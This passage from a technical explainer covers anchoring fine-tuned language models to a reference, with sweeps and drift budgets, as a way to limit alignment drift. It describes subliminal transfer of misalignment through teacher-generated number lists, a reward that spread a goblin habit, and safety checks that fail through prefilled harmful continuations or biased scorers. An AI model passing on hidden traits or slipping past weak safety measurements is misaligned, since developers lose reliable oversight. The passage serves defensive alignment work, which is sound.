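| Effect of the anchor | More transfer, except at the highest β | Less transfer |

Timing can't explain the disagreement, because a constant KL penalty also suppressed the French answers. Penalty strength is a more plausible explanation, since the effect of β in DPO reversed at 0.64. But when Yanagisawa and colleagues varied a constant KL penalty from 10 down to 0.0001, the transferred trait grew steadily as the penalty weakened, so the reversal may not occur in supervised training.

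Whether an anchor protects values probably depends on what it limits. A penalty on the weights leaves the training target unchanged but favours some ways of reaching it over others. A KL penalty on the training answers changes the target. At λ = 1, it moves the target for each token halfway back to the reference (see the section on output penalties), which weakens whatever signal the teacher's preference left in the data. But output penalties are not always safe, because DPO's β also comes from a KL penalty on outputs, and raising it increased transfer at first.

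The students' starting points also differed. The high-rank students that Feng and colleagues penalised had barely acquired the preference, so an anchor could hardly reduce it further, whereas most students in the liminal experiments had acquired some of it. Neither group tried the other's penalty. Separating these explanations would require training the same student on the same data with each penalty in turn, weight and KL, at several strengths.

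Targeting a known direction of change avoids the problem of limiting only its size. Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" steering vector to the model's activations during training, which reduced the pressure on the weights to move in that direction, and removed it afterwards. In a model trained on bad legal advice, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 25.3% to 1.0%. The model also learned less from the legal data, and misaligned answers in that field fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. In reinforcement learning on maths, accuracy reached 90.7% without the vector but stayed near its starting level of 66% with it. The method also requires knowing which trait to target, and the training data may not reveal it. For example, someone reading lists of numbers that pass on a love of cats would have no reason to look for that trait.

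### When the reference is flawed

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is already in the reference. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit grew over several generations, and no sudden drop in a test score revealed it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Later training spread the habit beyond that personality.

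The episode didn't test anchoring, but it shows that a widely used model can have a fault its developer hasn't noticed. Anchoring a new model to one of these models would have helped preserve the habit, and the same would be true of a more harmful one.

A limit on the size of a change may even bring such behaviour out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B to express emotional distress, which it was already known to do in some circumstances. Updating 5% of the adapter's parameters produced about as much distress as updating all of them. Two behaviours that the model had no known tendency toward, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required updating at least 25%. A tight limit on change could therefore block a new skill while still allowing training to bring out a fault the reference already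 has.

### An anchor that resists correction

Preference training is often meant to correct the reference's mistakes, and the anchor makes this harder. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in DPO. Suppose the reference favours the worse of two answers, with Δ_ref = −3, and training has reduced the error to Δ_θ = −1. The model still favours the worse answer. But because DPO compares the model with the reference, it multiplies the gradient by σ(−2), or 0.12, at β = 1. Without the reference, the factor would be σ(1), or 0.73. Training therefore slows before it has corrected the mistake.

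On a standard preference dataset, even a reference model that had already been through preference training gave the worse answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length may explain some of these cases, since a longer answer usually has a lower total probability, however good it is.

The same bias appears when training runs to completion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a KL penalty distorts the balance between two answers unless the reference is neutral between them. If people prefer the first answer 70% of the time and β = 1, a model trained with a neutral reference also chooses it 70% of the time. If the reference chooses it only 20% of the time, the trained model chooses it 37% of the time. Replacing KL with another divergence doesn't remove the distortion.

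A behaviour that the reference has almost lost is harder still to restore. Cha and Cho point out that such a behaviour rarely appears in the model's samples, so reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it. Small models distilled from larger ones often have this problem because they tend to lose rare behaviours. In Cha and Cho's experiments with the SmolLM2 family, aligning the model before distillation produced higher rewards than aligning it afterwards.

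Fine-tuning can sometimes reduce a bias in the reference despite the anchor. *BA-DPO* (2026) removes biases that human raters introduce into preference data. Its 8-billion-parameter reference model signed with a woman's name 46.5% of the time, and the debiased model did so 49% of the time, which is closer to an even split. The paper attributes the remaining gap from 50% to the reference.

### Why the reference may still be the safer default

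Removing the anchor doesn't remove the reference's faults, because fine-tuning starts from the same weights either way and support tickets contain little that would correct bad answers on other subjects. An unanchored model may keep most of the old faults and acquire new ones that nobody has tested for. The reference has at least been tested and used, and the results remain informative about a model that still behaves much like it.

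The limit that slows correction also slows damage. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

KL(adapted ‖ reference) ≤ (increase in average reward) / β.

If the average reward rises by 0.2 and β = 1, the divergence can be at most 0.2, whether the reward is right or wrong. Lambert reports that a KL penalty toward the reference is still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, and that alternatives often disappear in the next generation of models. This suggests that developers have found the penalty hard to replace, but it doesn't prove that the penalty protects values.

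Yuan and colleagues also argue against discarding the reference, because training without it is less robust. Their method keeps the reference where it ranks a pair correctly and treats it as neutral where it doesn't, replacing Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). In the example above, this change raises the gradient factor from 0.12 to 0.73. In their instruction-following tests, the method had an average relative improvement of 41.2% over ordinary DPO.

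That method needs preference labels to show where the reference is wrong. A developer who knows of a fault, such as Ministral-8B's weak refusals, can correct the reference and then anchor to the corrected model. A developer could also search the reference for unknown faults before relying on it, for instance by training only a small share of its parameters and checking which behaviours emerge.

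## How to choose the strength in practice

A developer can't calculate the best strength before training, so the practical method is to try several and measure both task loss and alignment loss for each. It helps to set the limits before seeing the results, because afterward it is tempting to accept whatever drift the best-performing model shows.

### A selection procedure

1. Choose the alignment measures and write down the largest acceptable drift on each, relative to the original reference. Include refusals of harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses too much.
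2. Divide the alignment prompts into three sets: one for training, if the anchor needs it, one for choosing the strength and one to leave untouched until the end.
3. Train with no anchor and at several strengths, each perhaps three times the last, using more than one seed. With weight averaging, one training run per seed covers the whole sweep.
4. Plot task performance against drift, with one point per strength, using held-out data for both.
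5. Discard every strength that exceeds a limit, and take the one with the best task performance among the rest.
6. Test the chosen model once on the untouched prompts, and on kinds of behaviour that played no part in the choice.

If no strength passes, the developer should try a different anchor or different data. Relaxing the limit would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

A final test that uses only direct requests can make a safety repair look almost complete when it isn't. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), a repair applied after fine-tuning cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers to direct requests from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original model's 1.4%. But when the team started each answer with four tokens that were not part of a refusal, the repaired model continued harmfully 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4%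 for the original.

### Why task validation picks too weak an anchor

A natural way to choose an anchor's strength is to tune it on task validation data, like a learning rate. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *GuirlVG* with the KL coefficient β while training a model to find buttons and other items in screenshots. Accuracy was 83.4% at their default β of 0.04, 84.7% with no penalty and 85.6% at β = 0.0001, so they continued with a penalty 400 times weaker than the default.

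That may well be the right choice for finding buttons, but screenshots provide almost no evidence about refusals, so the validation score can reflect the benefit of a weaker anchor without reflecting the harm to refusals. As in the two-direction example, more task data can make the choice even worse for refusals.

The scores may also be too noisy to show which strength works best for the task itself. Kang and colleagues later scaled the penalty by each answer's reward, which gave 87.4% at β = 0.0001 but only 77.5% at β = 0.000001. The smaller β applies practically no penalty, so that score should have been close to 84.7%. The seven-point gap suggests that runs vary by more than the two points that separated the original candidates.

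### A sweep in which no strength qualifies

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a sweep over KL penalty strengths that readers can use to practise choosing one. In this subliminal-learning experiment, a teacher with a malicious system prompt produced lists of numbers, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on up to 10,000 of them. The team repeated the training with three seeds at each penalty strength. After training, they asked the student eight open-ended questions, 20 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

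Suppose a developer will accept at most 10% misaligned answers and a loss of at most five points in task accuracy.

| Anchor | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 29.6% | 99.9% | Accuracy only |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% | Accuracy only |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% | Accuracy only |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% | Neither |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% | Misalignment only |
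| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% | Misalignment only |
| Penalty on the trait direction | 6.5% | 99.9% | Both |

No tested λ qualifies, and a finer sweep probably wouldn't find one. The accuracy loss reaches five points at about λ = 1.25, where interpolation gives roughly 17% misaligned answers. A developer who looked only at task accuracy would choose λ = 0, the most misaligned model in the table.

The accuracy figures seem to come from the training lists, which the student saw ten times. A near-perfect score on those lists means the student memorised numbers the teacher had picked more or less at random, and a KL penalty discourages memorisation. The KL models might have lost less accuracy on held-out data, so the table is more useful for practising how to choose a strength than for ranking the two penalties.

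### Penalising one known direction

The penalty in the last row limits movement toward one trait and leaves the model free to change in other ways. Before training, Liu and colleagues take a fixed set of questions, each with safe and malicious candidate answers. They record the log-probability that the reference model assigns to each answer under several system prompts, some malicious and some neutral. They then use these values to compute weights, **w**, that make the weighted sum of the log-probabilities higher under malicious prompts than under neutral ones.

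During training, they measure the student every five steps under its ordinary system prompt:

c = **w** · (ℓ_θ − ℓ_θ₀).

Here ℓ_θ lists the log-probabilities that the student gives to the candidate answers, and ℓ_θ₀ lists those of the reference. The loss gains the term

λ[ max(0, c − h)² + max(0, −h − c)² ],

which is zero as long as c stays between −h and h. They set h from how much the reference's own readings vary between questions.

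The exact λ hardly matters between 0.01 and 0.20. In a version of the experiment where the hidden trait was a love of owls, students trained without the penalty named the owl in 19.5% of answers, compared with 1.7% to 2.0% for students trained with λ in that range. However, the penalty sometimes reduced task accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments.

The method requires the developer to know which trait to look for. When the team penalised a random direction at right angles to the owl direction, the owl preference was 13.0%, compared with 15.4% for ordinary training in that comparison. But a control direction built after shuffling the animal labels cut the preference to 2.6%, almost as low as the real one did, which complicates the explanation. Perhaps it still restrained how the student answered questions about animals in general. The method also worked on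 two traits at once, but handling large or unknown sets of traits remains an open problem. A developer could add a moderate general anchor for traits nobody thought of, though Liu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### What a small evaluation can establish

The qualifying model in the table may actually exceed the 10% limit. Its 6.5% is the mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the standard error is about 3 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the mean extends to about 19%.

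If 160 independent answers were the only source of noise, the standard deviation between runs would be about 2 points, so most of the variation probably comes from training. A developer who plans to release one finished model needs to test it on many more questions, and other runs of the same recipe matter less. If the company will reuse the training recipe, it needs to train with more seeds.

Choosing the best result from a sweep adds another error. Suppose five strengths all have a true misalignment rate of 12%, and the developer tests each on 160 independent answers. The chance that at least one scores 10% or lower is about three in four. That strength would appear to pass only by luck, which is why a final test on fresh prompts is needed.

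A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence. Zero harmful answers out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%, and zero out of 300 with a rate of 1%. It is safer to accept a strength only if the upper end of the interval for its harmful-answer rate is below the limit, the same logic behind the equivalence tests that Elcock and colleagues used.

### Fixed penalties and drift budgets

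A fixed penalty sets a price on drift and lets the data determine how much drift occurs. A *drift budget* sets the amount and adjusts the price during training. The developer minimises L_task(θ) while requiring D(θ) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of drift, such as the average KL(reference ‖ adapted) on safety prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives the standard way to write such a problem for supervised fine-tuning:

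L_task(θ) + λ( D(θ) − ε ).

One limit on an average needs only one λ. After each training step, the developer updates it by

λ ← min( λ_max, max( 0, λ + η(D̂ − ε) ) ),

where D̂ is a recent average of the measured drift and η controls the speed of adjustment. With ε = 0.10 and η = 0.5, a measured drift of 0.30 raises λ by 0.10 per step. If drift then falls to 0.08, λ goes down by 0.01 per step.

A KL limit is hard to interpret without converting it to behaviour. In the two-outcome example from the first section, a reference that refuses 99% of the time is at a KL of about 0.07 from a model that refuses 90% of the time.

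*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) applied this update rule to the rate of harmful answers instead of the distance from a reference, using a small vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning. Without a budget, 12.2% of the model's answers to new adversarial prompts were harmful. With budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%, the rates were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The 20% budget was already satisfied, so its λ fell back to zero. With the 5% budget, training ended before the measured rate had reached the target.

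A fixed penalty could match the 10% budget, but only at the right value. Holding λ at 2, its peak in the budgeted run, gave 8.1% harmful answers. At 1.42, its final value in that run, the rate was 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty. So a developer can't simply copy the final λ from a budgeted run into a fixed-penalty run.

Budgets fail if the measurement is biased. When a scorer overstates the rate by b, the rule holds the true rate at ε − b. One scorer that Han tested overstated refusals of harmless requests by 16 points, so no model could meet the 10% limit on such refusals. The coefficient on refusals kept rising although the true rate was about 2%, which made the separate budget for harm harder to meet. Harmful answers fell only from 13.1% to 11.9%. After Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers, harmful answers fell to 6.1%.

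Some training algorithms can also cancel the coefficient's effect. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the scored probability of harm, that division removes the factor 1 + λ. In these runs, λ climbed above 3 without making the model any safer.

Even a working budget doesn't guarantee the same result every time. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained coding models under a budget of 1.0, and one run finished at 0.859 while another finished at 1.072. The limit also applies only where the developer measures it. With the best version of Han's method, 12.8% of answers on an unfamiliar set of attacks were harmful despite the 10% budget, still fewer than the 28.9% after ordinary training.

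A simpler alternative is a fixed penalty that acts only above the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses one instead of an adjustable coefficient, and the penalty on the trait direction works similarly. To see the difference, let x be the drift, ½(x − 1)² the task loss and 0.3 the limit. The last column shows what happens if new data move the task's optimum from 1 to 2.

| Method | Drift at first | Drift after the data change |
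|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty ½λx², λ = 2.33 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Penalty λ·max(0, x − 0.3), λ = 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Budget of 0.3 | 0.3 (λ settles at 0.7) | 0.3 (λ settles at 1.7) |

The ordinary penalty meets the limit at only one value of λ, and that value no longer meets it after the change. The thresholded penalty works at any λ above 0.7 before the change and above 1.7 after it, but a developer doesn't know these minimums in advance.

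All three methods in this example limit an average. *Beyond Average Safety* instead limits how often the loss on individual safety examples may rise too far above the reference's, and corrects the gradient at each step to enforce this. The method needs a separate safety dataset, and it modestly reduced task accuracy.

When task performance has a hard minimum, a developer can instead cap the task loss and improve safety as far as the cap allows. Bach and colleagues allowed the task loss to rise by 0.1, but their approximate update did not strictly enforce this cap. On test data, the loss rose by about 0.1 in one model and about 0.2 in the other two. The developer therefore still has to check that the finished model is within the cap.

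### One strength for many customers

A provider that fine-tunes models for many customers may want one setting for all of them. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared setting with RESTA, an existing repair method. RESTA subtracts the weights of a deliberately corrupted model from those of the aligned one, multiplies the difference by λ and adds the result to each customer's model. This moves the customer's model away from the corrupted model rather than toward the reference, but λ has the same role as an anchoring strength.

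The team tested the same values of λ on two customers' models, one trained on harmful examples and the other trained to summarise conversations. As λ increased, the share of safe answers from the first model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, which still left a quarter of its answers unsafe at the strongest setting. That setting ruined the second model, whose summary score, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

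Using one strength for all customers raises the same problem as using one weight for all parameters. A provider could solve it by keeping the same limits for everyone and choosing the strength separately for each customer. Every model would then need a safety and task evaluation, although repairs that only combine model weights need no further training.

Li and colleagues improved the repair itself. Their method, TRACE, trains a low-rank patch on a series of increasingly corrupted models to restore refusals without disturbing ordinary tasks. The provider adds the same patch to every customer's model at full strength. In the two-customer test, TRACE reached 99.7% safe answers and a summary score of 50.4%. However, they trained the patch on one fixed refusal sentence and left refusals of borderline requests for later work. A provider should measure those refusals before using the patch.

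### Retuning when the data or the training change

A strength chosen for one run may not suit the next. Li and colleagues left several repair methods at their usual settings while customers trained on the same harmful data for 5 to 30 passes. On one Qwen model, the share of safe answers rose from 44% to 83% with one method and fell from 36% to 23% with another. Because the direction of the change depended on the method, a developer can't apply a standard correction for longer training.

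A developer should therefore keep the same limits but repeat the sweep whenever the dataset, learning rate or number of passes changes much. The new sweep can start with the previous strength and nearby values, provided the developer first checks whether the code sums or averages the task loss.

### Drift over repeated adaptations

Companies often adapt a model again when their needs change, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that each round can weaken alignment. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn and, after each one, calculated a safety score out of 100 that combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias.

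| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor keeps most of each update out of directions that matter for safety and adds a KL penalty on safety prompts. After training on each subject, it compares the model's refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts with the original model's. If the rate has dropped by more than 5% of its original value, SafeAnchor briefly trains the model on safety examples to restore it.

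The comparison with the original matters because small changes add up, as they did with reference resets. If a developer allowed a 5% loss from the previous version in each round, the score could fall to 77% of the original after five rounds and 60% after ten, even though every round passed its test. SafeAnchor's KL penalty has this weakness because its reference is the model from the previous round.

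Its limit also covers only refusals. The combined safety score fell by 10.7% over the five subjects, more than twice the tolerance. The probe prompts came from the same benchmark as the refusal part of that score, so a separate jailbreak test is more convincing. After three subjects, the model scored 81.3 on the jailbreak test, compared with 38.7 for ordinary LoRA.

SafeAnchor lost about two points per round. On a test of 200 prompts with a refusal rate near 90%, the standard error is also about two points, so a comparison with the previous version would usually miss a loss of that size. A comparison with the original would probably detect the ten points lost over five rounds. A company should therefore keep the original model, its test results and a set of unused prompts as long as it continues to adapt the model. If it still has the earlier training data, it could also start each round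 from the original and train on all the data together, which takes more compute but stops drift from carrying over between rounds.
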